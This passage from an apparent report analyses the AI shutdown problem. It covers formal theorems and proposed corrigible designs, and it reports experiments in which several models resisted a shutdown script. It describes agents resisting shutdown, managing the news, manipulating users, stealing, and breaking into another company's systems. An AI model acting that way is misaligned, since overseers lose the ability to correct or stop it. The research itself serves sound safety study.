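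The correction also gives the agent an incentive to do what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Waiting for the result has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. An agent with no access to its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets a bad outcome, so that people shut it down.

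Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin case. The machinery case looked harder, because the balancing itself causes it. They suspected that no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, and that a solution might have to give up utility maximisation. Writing U_S is also difficult, because an agent running a building site shouldn't let go of its cranes the moment someone presses the button.

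### Thornley's three theorems

These proofs apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley set out to show that the difficulty arises under weaker assumptions. In Thornley's framework, an agent has preferences between trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, and between lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. X ≻ Y means the agent strictly prefers X to Y. An agent with no preference between X and Y may be indifferent, which means any small improvement to X would make it prefer the improved X to Y. It may instead have a preferential gap, where a small improvement need not create a preference.

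The First Theorem concerns a situation in which the agent can affect only the probability that someone presses the button. That probability is g if it leaves the button alone, a lower number f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher number h if it tries to cause one. Write Off for what follows a press and On for what follows otherwise. The theorem has two parts:

- If On ≻ Off, the agent reliably tries to prevent the press.
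- If Off ≻ On, the agent reliably tries to cause it.

The theorem needs six conditions:

- *Option Set Independence:* the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
- *Backward Induction:* it predicts what it would do at the next step and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:* it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to interfere with the button.
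- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:* moving probability between lotteries it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity:* if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Better Chances:* it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

The proof uses Backward Induction to treat the three actions as the lotteries f·Off + (1 − f)·On, g·Off + (1 − g)·On and h·Off + (1 − h)·On. By the two indifference conditions and Transitivity, it can treat On and Off as the same outcomes whichever action came before. Prevention gives the lowest probability of Off, f, so by Better Chances it is the best choice for an agent that prefers On.

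An agent with no preference between On and Off escapes this result. The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will often have one. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and *Completeness*, which rules out preferential gaps. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then

Z ≻ X implies Z ≻ Y, and X ≻ Z implies Y ≻ Z

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. Completeness means that the lack of preference must be indifference, and Transitivity then carries each preference across. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer at each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it cares which it gets, and the button may decide that.

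Interfering with a button usually costs time and resources, which might deter the agent. The Third Theorem addresses this. It keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds *Pareto Indifference*: the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown. It also assumes some patience. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for utility i now and j later, leaving out any steps that stay the same. For some positive e, k and l,

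⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, j⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

so the agent will give up e now for a large enough gain later, and won't accept e now for a large enough loss later. Then at least one of these holds:

- ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ ≻ ⟨i, shutdown⟩
- ⟨i, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨i + e, j − le⟩

The proof compares ⟨i, j⟩ with ⟨i, shutdown⟩. By Completeness, the agent either likes ⟨i, j⟩ at least as much as ⟨i, shutdown⟩ or prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩. Transitivity gives the first line in the first case and the second line in the second. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will also give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before the next step. More patient agents will give up more. The theorem establishes only what the agent prefers. Whether the agent acts on that preference depends on whether the sacrifice would prevent the button from being pressed.

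To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, developers must be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. The obvious candidate is indifference to manipulation, which a company could try to train away by penalising interference. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance. An agent penalised for blocking the button might learn to avoid only that, and later build a decoy button or mislead its operators. Its aversion to manipulation might also be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity. Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly help, but describes this examination as cursory. Auditors deciding whether to let training resume could at least ask a developer which condition its system violates, and how the developer knows.

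### A result about single rewards

Nayebi's no-go proposition uses a setting closer to reinforcement learning. The agent has imperfect information about its situation and maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. The proposition covers environments with three features:

- An action OFF shuts the agent down permanently, with reward 0 from then on.
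- An action REWIRE permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r, more than twice the largest ordinary reward.
- Some states that people consider catastrophic carry a positive reward.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across this whole class. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent won't shut down if it expects a positive return from continuing. REWIRE is worth r/(1 − γ), more than any honest course of action can yield. With γ = 0.9 and ordinary rewards of at most 1, honest work yields at most 10, but rewiring with r = 2.1 yields 21. Finally, in some environment in the class, the agent can reach a large reward only by passing through a catastrophic state, and its best policy is to do so.

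Much of this follows from how Nayebi built the class. Fixing the reward for shutdown at 0 rules out any attempt to balance it. The rewiring step assumes that the agent cares about the rewards it will receive later, but an agent that judged its plans by its present reward function might see no benefit in changing those rewards. Maximising a single number can't be the problem by itself, because Nayebi's own proposed design also combines five weighted scores into one. The proposition is a good reason to distrust a plain task reward where tampering is possible, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never produce a corrigible agent.

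### What human control requires

A working button is of little use if the person in charge of it doesn't know when to press it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define a property of the agent and the human together, which they call shutdown instructability. It has three parts:

- *Obedience:* if the person were to request shutdown, the system and any agents it had created would shut down with probability 1.
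- *Vigilance:* the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue. The agent must act so that this holds with probability 1.
- *Caution:* shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person with negative utility, where zero is a neutral level. This stops an agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.

They prove that an agent with all three properties gives the person an expected utility of at least zero. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least zero.

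Another theorem explains why an agent that merely does what is good for people might not leave them in control. Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive under a change in what a person wants and how they act if, after the change, the agent still leaves them at least as well off as shutdown would. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that keeps the person vigilant. Their counterexample is a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down exactly when it should, but if the user came to care about being obeyed, they would be better off without it.

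The requirements are demanding. A single lapse of attention violates the vigilance requirement, and supervising an agent constantly may be impractical. Both vigilance and caution refer to what the person truly values, and Carey and Everitt concede that developers who could write that down could simply build an agent to maximise it. The definition also permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the net effect was good. Most importantly for a resumption decision, even a perfect proof about an AI system would leave open whether its overseers were vigilant enough.

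### Must an advanced agent have complete preferences?

Two of Thornley's theorems assume Completeness, as does the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which turns preferences into a utility function. The usual reason for expecting advanced AI to satisfy Completeness is a money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes these as arguments in which an agent that violates some supposed requirement of rationality ends up paying for something it could have kept for free.

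Suppose an agent has no preference between a trip to Rome and a trip to Kyoto, and adding 50 euros to the Rome trip wouldn't change that. It starts with the Rome trip and 50 euros, and swaps them for the Kyoto trip. Then it swaps the Kyoto trip for the Rome trip without the money. It had no objection to either trade, but it has lost 50 euros.

The agent could avoid the loss and keep Kyoto, without completing its preferences, by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, rely on substantive assumptions, and that a crucial one is probably false. Even if incomplete preferences always led to losses, training would remove them only if it exposed the agent to those losses. So there is no proof that advanced AI must have complete preferences. But a gap in an agent's preferences helps only if it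 falls between being shut down and continuing to run, and developers would have to show that a trained system has that gap.

Maximising utility doesn't by itself imply resisting shutdown either. An agent's utility can depend on its whole history, including whether it ignored a request. Such an agent may satisfy every axiom of expected utility, including Completeness, and still not interfere with its shutdown button, because it violates Thornley's condition of indifference to manipulation.

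### The shutdown problem restated

Thorstad builds a broader objection on this possibility in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026). Thorstad asks whether the shutdown problem supports the claim that AI threatens human survival, and considers Thornley's version too broad for that purpose. In the restated problem, when an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, it must shut down if asked and must not try to prevent such requests. Otherwise it should pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

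Thorstad's main argument is that Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but may drop it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request could change an agent's choice, either because it cares about not disobeying or because it treats the request as evidence that something is wrong.

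A rough calculation shows how a shutdown request could work as evidence. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the agent if it goes well and −1,000 if it causes a disaster, and shutting down is worth 0. Continuing is then better as long as the probability of disaster is below 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. If an urgent request raises the agent's estimate from 1 percent to 20 percent, the expected value of continuing falls from 89 to −120, and the agent stops. But if the agent is confident that its operators are mistaken, its estimate might rise only to 2 percent, and it would continue. An agent that doesn't count the disaster as a loss would continue at any probability.

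Thorstad replies that defenders of the theorem must then argue that agents would care so little about human preferences that they would cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues only the much weaker claim that perfect alignment is hard. But whether an agent responds well to a warning depends on what it learned in training. Soares and colleagues described an AI told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Carey and Everitt also note that agents designed to learn human preferences may ignore instructions if they start with inaccurate beliefs.

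The experiments Thorstad reviews give some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models of 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 percent. A follow-up at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Clear instructions evidently matter a great deal, but none of these tasks involved a catastrophe or gave a model much to lose by stopping.

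Dropping the ban on causing shutdown makes the problem easier, because an agent that wants to be switched off no longer fails automatically. Soares and colleagues worried that such an agent would manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson argue that this danger is not so serious, since an agent with access to its own off button would press it. But then it would do no work, so designers would still have to find a way to make it useful.

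Limiting the problem to catastrophic circumstances makes it harder to check whether anyone has solved it. An agent could resist shutdown in everyday work and still meet Thorstad's requirements, provided it accepted shutdown when a catastrophe was near. Developers can't stage a real catastrophe to test this, and an agent might recognise a simulated one. If the agent accepts shutdown only when it agrees that the danger is real, people are relying on its judgement when they have most reason to doubt it. Thorstad's objection weakens the case for a halt that rests on these theorems alone. A developer who wanted to use the same reasoning to argue for resuming would need evidence that its system counts the catastrophe as a loss and gives a warning enough weight to change its decision.

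## Proposed solutions to the shutdown problem and what their proofs assume

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to pay attention when they try to switch it off, because the attempt is evidence about what they want. One design from 2016 formalizes this idea in a theorem. Later designs give the agent no preference about when shutdown comes, a high score for waiting for permission, or the goal of being shut down. Each design has a proof that depends on assumptions someone would have to check in a trained network before using the proof to justify resuming development.

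### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- announce its plan and wait, after which the person either lets it act, yielding U, or switches it off, yielding 0

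The robot's only goal is to maximise the person's utility. A rational person lets it act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can't be lower than E[U], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is therefore never a mistake, and that it is strictly the best choice if the robot thinks U could be positive and could be negative. Its advantage over the next best choice is

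Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

Suppose the robot assigns its action an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting for the person to decide has an expected value of 8, because the person will block the action if it would be worth −20, so leaving the switch alone raises the expected value by 4.

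The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision depends on U. If the person decided by tossing a coin, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself. Mistakes by the person also reduce the gain. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is more than the 4 from acting at once only if e is below a third. If the robot becomes 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot waits only if e is below about 2 percent.

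Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of U should wait only for a person who never errs. They think this is sometimes right; for example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also model human error more favorably than the calculation above does, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise. But the incentive to defer still weakens as the robot becomes surer of what people want, and a more capable robot will probably become sure sooner.

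That would be harmless if the robot were always right when it was sure. The theorem guarantees something close to this by assuming that the robot's initial beliefs about U match the true odds. A robot that wrongly assigns zero probability to a bad outcome expects to gain nothing by waiting, and would act at once if asking had any downside.

### When the robot knows more than the person

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code,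 written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. A user with version 1.0 expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses. A user with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. Half of users have version 2.0, so the overall expected payoff is 1.

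The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so users with version 1.0 refuse and users with version 2.0 approve. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement. So even an assistant that perfectly shares the goals of a perfectly rational user bypasses the off switch half the time in this example.

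The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. The user can then run the code only when it matches the computer, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. But they also construct cases in which partial remedies (giving the person more information or allowing a message of limited length) make the best assistant defer less often.

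They also prove that an assistant never needs to defer to a person if it already knows everything relevant that the person knows. Very capable AI could come close to this, so a proof that one model defers might not hold for a better-informed successor.

If such an assistant shares people's payoff, its behaviour can be defended because it bypasses the switch only when they can expect to benefit by their own standards. But when a company pauses, the main doubt is usually whether an AI system really has people's goals. The model also assumes that asking for approval doesn't reduce the payoff and that the game lasts a single round.

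### Preferences only between runs of equal length

The POST-Agents Proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) is meant to work even if the agent's goals are wrong. It starts by giving up Completeness, the condition that an agent has no gaps in its preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same shutdown time, but none between trajectories with different shutdown times. For instance, a money-making agent would rather earn $5 than $3 before a shutdown on Friday, but it has no preference between earning $3 before that shutdown and earning $500 before one a week later.

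Such an agent might seem likely to toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley rules this out with a longer argument.

A real agent can't be sure how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley proves that POST extends from trajectories to these lotteries under three further conditions. First, the agent never prefers one lottery to another without preferring some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Second, its preferences don't form a cycle. Third, if it has any preference between lotteries that share only some of their possible lengths, it has one in the clearest cases, where one option is very probably better and never worse. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley argues that this covers every real choice a competent agent faces, because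 an agent that gave a length zero probability could never change its mind about it and would accept absurd bets against that length.

Thornley expects that competent agents won't pay to change the odds of outcomes they have no preference between. For example, a customer with no preference among ice-cream flavours won't pay a dollar to bias a wheel that picks their free flavour. Together with the previous step, this implies Neutrality: the agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good at every possible length and better at some length, regardless of how the two options affect the odds of each length.

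Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. If so, some way of allowing shutdown is better than resisting for at least one length of time the agent might run, and no worse for any other. In that case, a neutral agent that never takes an option when it prefers another will not resist.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or resist:

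| | Short run | Long run | Expected utility | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% chance, worth 1 | 50% chance, worth 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Resist | 10% chance, worth 0.5 | 90% chance, worth 3.5 | 3.2 | 4 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has an expected value of 3.2, against 2.5 for leaving the button alone. A neutral agent leaves the button alone because doing so is better whether the run is short (1 against 0.5) or long (4 against 3.5).

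Neutrality doesn't settle the choice when one option is better in short runs and another in long runs, as with most investments. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, by which the agent adds up the utility it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is. In the table, the agent compares 5 with 4. The derivation assumes that the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility among lotteries of any one length, that its preferences are transitive, and that it is indifferent to replacing one part of a lottery with another when it is indifferent between the two parts. To make utilities comparable across lengths, designers train the agent to be indifferent between chosen pairs of fifty-fifty lotteries.

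Suppose an agent can earn 1 dollar now, or nothing now and 3 dollars later if it is still running. If it gives equal weight to being shut down early and to staying on, it compares 1 + 1 = 2 with 0 + 3 = 3 and invests. The weights can be unequal, since designers can rescale the utilities so that the agent treats early shutdown as rare, but the agent must not be able to change them. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. Such a person would still save money but wouldn't spend any on staying alive.

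Thorstad compares the reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion, which is that you shouldn't pay your taxes because you'll be richer if you don't, whether or not you go to jail. Someone who reasons this way ignores that paying makes jail less likely, and a neutral agent similarly disregards the good it could do by running for longer. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins in a small grid and can press a button to prolong the game. A neutral agent chooses at random whether to press it, however many more coins it could collect in the longer game.

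Thornley answers objections of this kind by arguing that the reasoning fails for people because they would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference for running longer, so the reasoning is not irrational for it, but the agent could still be much less useful than an ordinary one.

A neutral agent could also be reckless, as Thornley acknowledges. Suppose an agent can earn its user 1 dollar honestly or steal 2, and will earn another 100 if it stays on. Its chance of staying on is 99 percent if it is honest and 1 percent if it steals. Honesty therefore earns about 100 dollars on average, compared with about 3 for theft. The neutral agent still steals, because theft earns more if it is shut down (2 dollars rather than 1) and more if it stays on (102 rather than 101).

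Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down, retrain it to dislike theft, and repeat this until it behaves well. Only its neutrality has to be right the first time. This reply is strong only when people can undo the damage. The prospect of shutdown, which might deter an ordinary agent from a catastrophic act, doesn't deter a neutral one.

The proof also has exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the best site, in which case it gives up nothing by resisting shutdown. Thornley suggests installing several independent ways to shut it down. The agent might also "manage the news" by resisting shutdown only when staying on is profitable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it can make 3 dollars by staying on, and people are likely to shut it down if the toss goes well. It could prepare a robot that resists shutdown only after a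 good toss. More of its long runs would then be profitable, which would raise their average value from 2.5 to about 3.3 dollars before the robot's cost, while short runs would stay at 2. If the robot costs 1 dollar, subtracting that from both averages leaves a sum of about 3.3, compared with 4.5 without the robot, so the agent doesn't build it. If the robot costs less than about 42 cents, the agent does.

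Thornley expects such schemes either to require a lot of resources or to be easy to spot, because a neutral agent won't spend resources hiding them from the people who might shut it down. That seems plausible, but it is a forecast about future systems, not part of the proof. The expectation that training can produce the required gap in preferences is also a forecast. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) have begun to test it in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

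### Nayebi's ranked safety values

An agent can also earn utility directly for deferring to people. Nayebi gives it five scores and adds them up with weights that put safety ahead of the task. The weights in the last column are an example, for a task score between −1 and 1:

| Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or shutting down without it | 22 |
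| Access to the off switch | 0 if the agent leaves the switch's chance of working unchanged, otherwise negative | 13 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 | 11 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent leaves a range of other goals as achievable as if it had done nothing, otherwise negative | 10 |
| The task | How useful the result is | 1 |

The weights must be far enough apart. If B is the largest possible task score and c is the smallest impact penalty that the designers want to count, the conditions are

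w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + B·w₅

w₃ > ½w₄ + B·w₅

w₄ > (2B/c)·w₅

When B and c both equal 1, the example gives 22 > 17, 11 > 6 and 10 > 2, so all three hold.

Nayebi then proves that in a single round of the partially observable game, every optimal policy waits for approval whatever the agent has observed, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact. It pursues the task only within those limits. An agent that acts without approval loses 44 points on deference and could gain at most 34 from truthfulness, impact and the task combined. In the file-deletion example, an agent with an optimal policy would wait whichever code it had. If it said nothing, the pair's payoff would be 1 instead of 1.75. But Nayebi's version of the game allows messages, and the agent raises the payoff to 2 by truthfully telling the user which code it has.

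An agent that gets most of its utility from waiting will obviously wait, but the proof also shows that a few separate scores are enough, and that the result holds under differences in knowledge that undermine the original off-switch argument. It doesn't show whether training can produce an agent with these scores, so Nayebi also works out what happens if the agent has learned them imperfectly.

The bounds use three safety margins, which measure how much an agent loses by breaking the rules on deference, truthfulness and impact. In the example they are 44 − 34 = 10, 22 − 12 = 10 and 10 − 2 = 8. Let m be the largest error in the learned total score and p the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. For a single round,

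P(failure) ≤ (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/8) × (p + 4m)

where failure means acting or shutting down without approval, lying, or having an impact that carries a penalty. If p and m are both 0.001, the bound is 0.325 × 0.005, or about 0.16 percent.

Over many rounds the bound is much weaker. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later round. The proof first subtracts from every margin the quantity 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where W is the sum of the weights (with the task weight multiplied by B). In the example W is 57. With γ = 0.05 the subtraction is 6, which leaves margins of 4, 4 and 2. For T rounds,

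P(failure) ≤ (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2) × (p + 4m/(1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

With the same errors of 0.001, this gives:

| Rounds | Last factor | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 11% |
| 3 | 421 | 219%, which rules nothing out |

To keep the bound below 1 percent for ten rounds, the combined error (the middle factor) would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

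A higher γ would slow the growth, but every margin has to stay positive after the subtraction, and no choice of weights allows this unless γ is below 1/11. The bound therefore grows more than elevenfold with every added round, and it covers only agents that care very little about the future. At γ = 0.05, a reward two rounds away counts for 1/400 of an immediate one. The bound is an upper limit, so a real agent could fail less often, and a sharper proof might give a much lower bound. The current one provides little information about an agent that works for hundreds of steps.

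The same theorem also bounds gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if no failure occurs, the bound allows up to a 96 percent chance that this measure passes 0.9 within ten rounds.

The assumption about errors is stricter than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, an average that developers can estimate by testing. The theorems require the error to stay below m in every possible history, including untested ones. A network that is nearly always accurate but badly wrong in one rare situation would not meet this assumption.

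Even with perfect scores, someone has to approve everything the agent does. A coding agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a tired supervisor will start approving them unread. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on balance adopts Carey and Everitt's requirement that the supervisor be vigilant, so it wouldn't cover this case. Nayebi leaves the list of actions open, so a designer could count a whole plan as one action. There would then be fewer approvals, but each would be harder to judge. Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and offers them as a guide to what developers should measure. They seem more useful for that than as grounds for approving a training run.

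### An AI that wants to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) drops the usual ban on an AI seeking shutdown, as Goldstein and Robinson did before. The AI's main goal is to get itself shut down, and its second goal, if it can't, is to be helpful. A system too weak to reach its off switch therefore helps its users, while one capable enough to worry people reaches the switch and stops, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

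The AI must also stop quickly and without doing damage. Conitzer would put it inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it. The AI should be able to use any ability that would worry the developers to get out of the inner sandbox quickly. If they fear that it might gain open access to the internet, they can set up a public website that triggers shutdown the first time the AI visits. If they fear manipulation, they can let the AI out for solving puzzles about what people think and want, provided this is easier than manipulating a real person.

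Conitzer sketches a proof that describes each AI by its scores on a list of capabilities. It assumes that for every dangerous set of scores there is a lower set for which four things are true:

1. Any AI with at least these lower scores can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI that lies between the two sets before they try anything more powerful.
3. That AI will break out immediately and press the button.
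4. Developers will then stop creating stronger AI.

It follows that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI, because the developers would first have tested a weaker system, watched it shut itself down, and stopped.

Suppose there is just one capability, and a score of 60 on it is enough to leave the inner sandbox while 80 is dangerous. A company that tests models at 50, 70 and then 90 will stop at 70, but one that goes straight from 50 to 90 gets no warning. The design therefore depends on increasing capability in small steps, which a company can plan for but can't guarantee, because it doesn't know exactly what a training run will produce.

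The third assumption is that the AI has the goal its developers meant to give it. Conitzer points out that a model trained to complete every task might put off shutting down until it had achieved its second goal as fully as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world. A sophisticated AI might also help similar systems shut down before doing so itself, reasoning that they would then be likely to do the same for it.

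The fourth assumption itself requires an indefinite pause once a model has pressed the button, so the proof no longer applies if a company carries on. Conitzer worries that developers would simply strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and that competition would push them to take larger risks each time. Conitzer thinks it might make sense to proceed if they first studied the event and learned something that made them comfortable doing so. Whether they had learned enough would again be a matter of judgement.

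Conitzer proposes adding the design to other safety measures and doesn't claim that it is sufficient by itself. It has a clear advantage over ordinary tripwires, which a hostile AI would try to avoid, because this AI has the goal of setting the tripwire off. It might also work when developers have overlooked a dangerous ability, if the AI first acquires another ability that lets it reach the button. But adding the design could also do harm if people came to depend on a system for years before it found a way to switch itself off.

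### Supposing one design had a complete proof

Nayebi's design offers the most, so suppose a company could prove that its next model had exactly those five values and would keep them over any number of rounds. The proof would remove the central fear behind the shutdown problem, that a capable system would fight its operators for control. It would also address much of the harm an agent can do before anyone considers shutting it down. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July without permission, which an agent with these values would have had to ask for first.

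The other designs offer less protection against early harm. Thornley's neutral agent might have carried out the same break-in and then let staff switch it off. Conitzer's agent would have used its hacking skills to reach its own off switch, if that was easier than breaking into another company. A proof about any finished model would also not cover the weeks of training before its values were in place.

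The truthfulness score penalises false statements, but an agent could still manipulate people by choosing which true things to tell them. Nayebi relies on the low-impact score to block statements that steer people towards something irreversible, so the protection depends on which goals the designers chose for measuring impact. A supervisor can also approve a terrible plan after receiving only accurate information.

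The proof would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. A deferential model obeys whoever is in charge, and that may be a criminal who has stolen its files. The low-impact score would limit what the model proposed, but the thief could retrain the model without it. One purpose of Anthropic's pause was to protect such files better.

Nor would it make other companies' models safer, and by skipping the approvals those companies could offer a faster product.

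People who agree about the total risk can therefore disagree about how much of it the proof removes. Suppose two people each put the risk of catastrophe from resuming at 20 percent and would resume only if it were 10 percent or less. One thinks 15 of the 20 percentage points come from AI systems escaping control, and the other thinks 15 come from misuse and competitors. If the proof removes all the risk of escape and nothing else, the first person's estimate falls to 5 percent and the second's to 15, so only the first would resume.

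## Guaranteed-safe AI and proofs that rest on a model of the world

Guaranteed-safe AI puts a checker between an AI system and the world, whereas corrigibility proofs concern the system's goals. The checker allows an action only if it comes with a proof that the action is safe. In principle, even a system with bad goals could then do useful work, because the checker would block any harmful action.

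*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and divided it into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The bridge example supports having a theory more than it supports requiring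 proofs, since bridge builders presumably also learned a lot from the collapses.

### From a proposed action to a certificate

Suppose a water company wants an AI system to decide how much chlorine to add to the drinking water. Too little lets germs survive, and too much makes the water harmful. The scheme might work like this:

1. Engineers write the world model. The concentration is the chlorine added per minute divided by the water flowing per minute, and the flow is always between 1,000 and 4,000 litres a minute.
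2. The company and the health authorities agree on a specification: between 0.2 and 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre.
3. The AI proposes adding 2,000 milligrams a minute and supplies a proof that this meets the specification.
4. A small program checks the proof. The concentration is at most 2,000/1,000 = 2 and at least 2,000/4,000 = 0.5, so the proof is valid.
5. A gatekeeper passes the command to the pump. If the AI had proposed 5,000 milligrams, the concentration could have reached 5, no valid proof would exist, and the gatekeeper would have blocked the command.

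The model allows any flow within the range, without predicting when people will take showers, and the proof has to work for every such flow. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to combine ranges like this one with probabilities, such as the chance that a pump fails.

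Caution can lead the gatekeeper to block doses that would have been fine. If the engineers can only say that the flow is between 500 and 12,000 litres, no fixed dose is provably safe, because the highest possible flow is 24 times the lowest, while the highest acceptable concentration is only 20 times the lowest. The gatekeeper would then block every fixed dose.

The certificate can also cover a whole controller before anyone switches it on. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification for this case:

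P(the AI's control harms someone whom doing nothing would not have harmed) < 1/10,000

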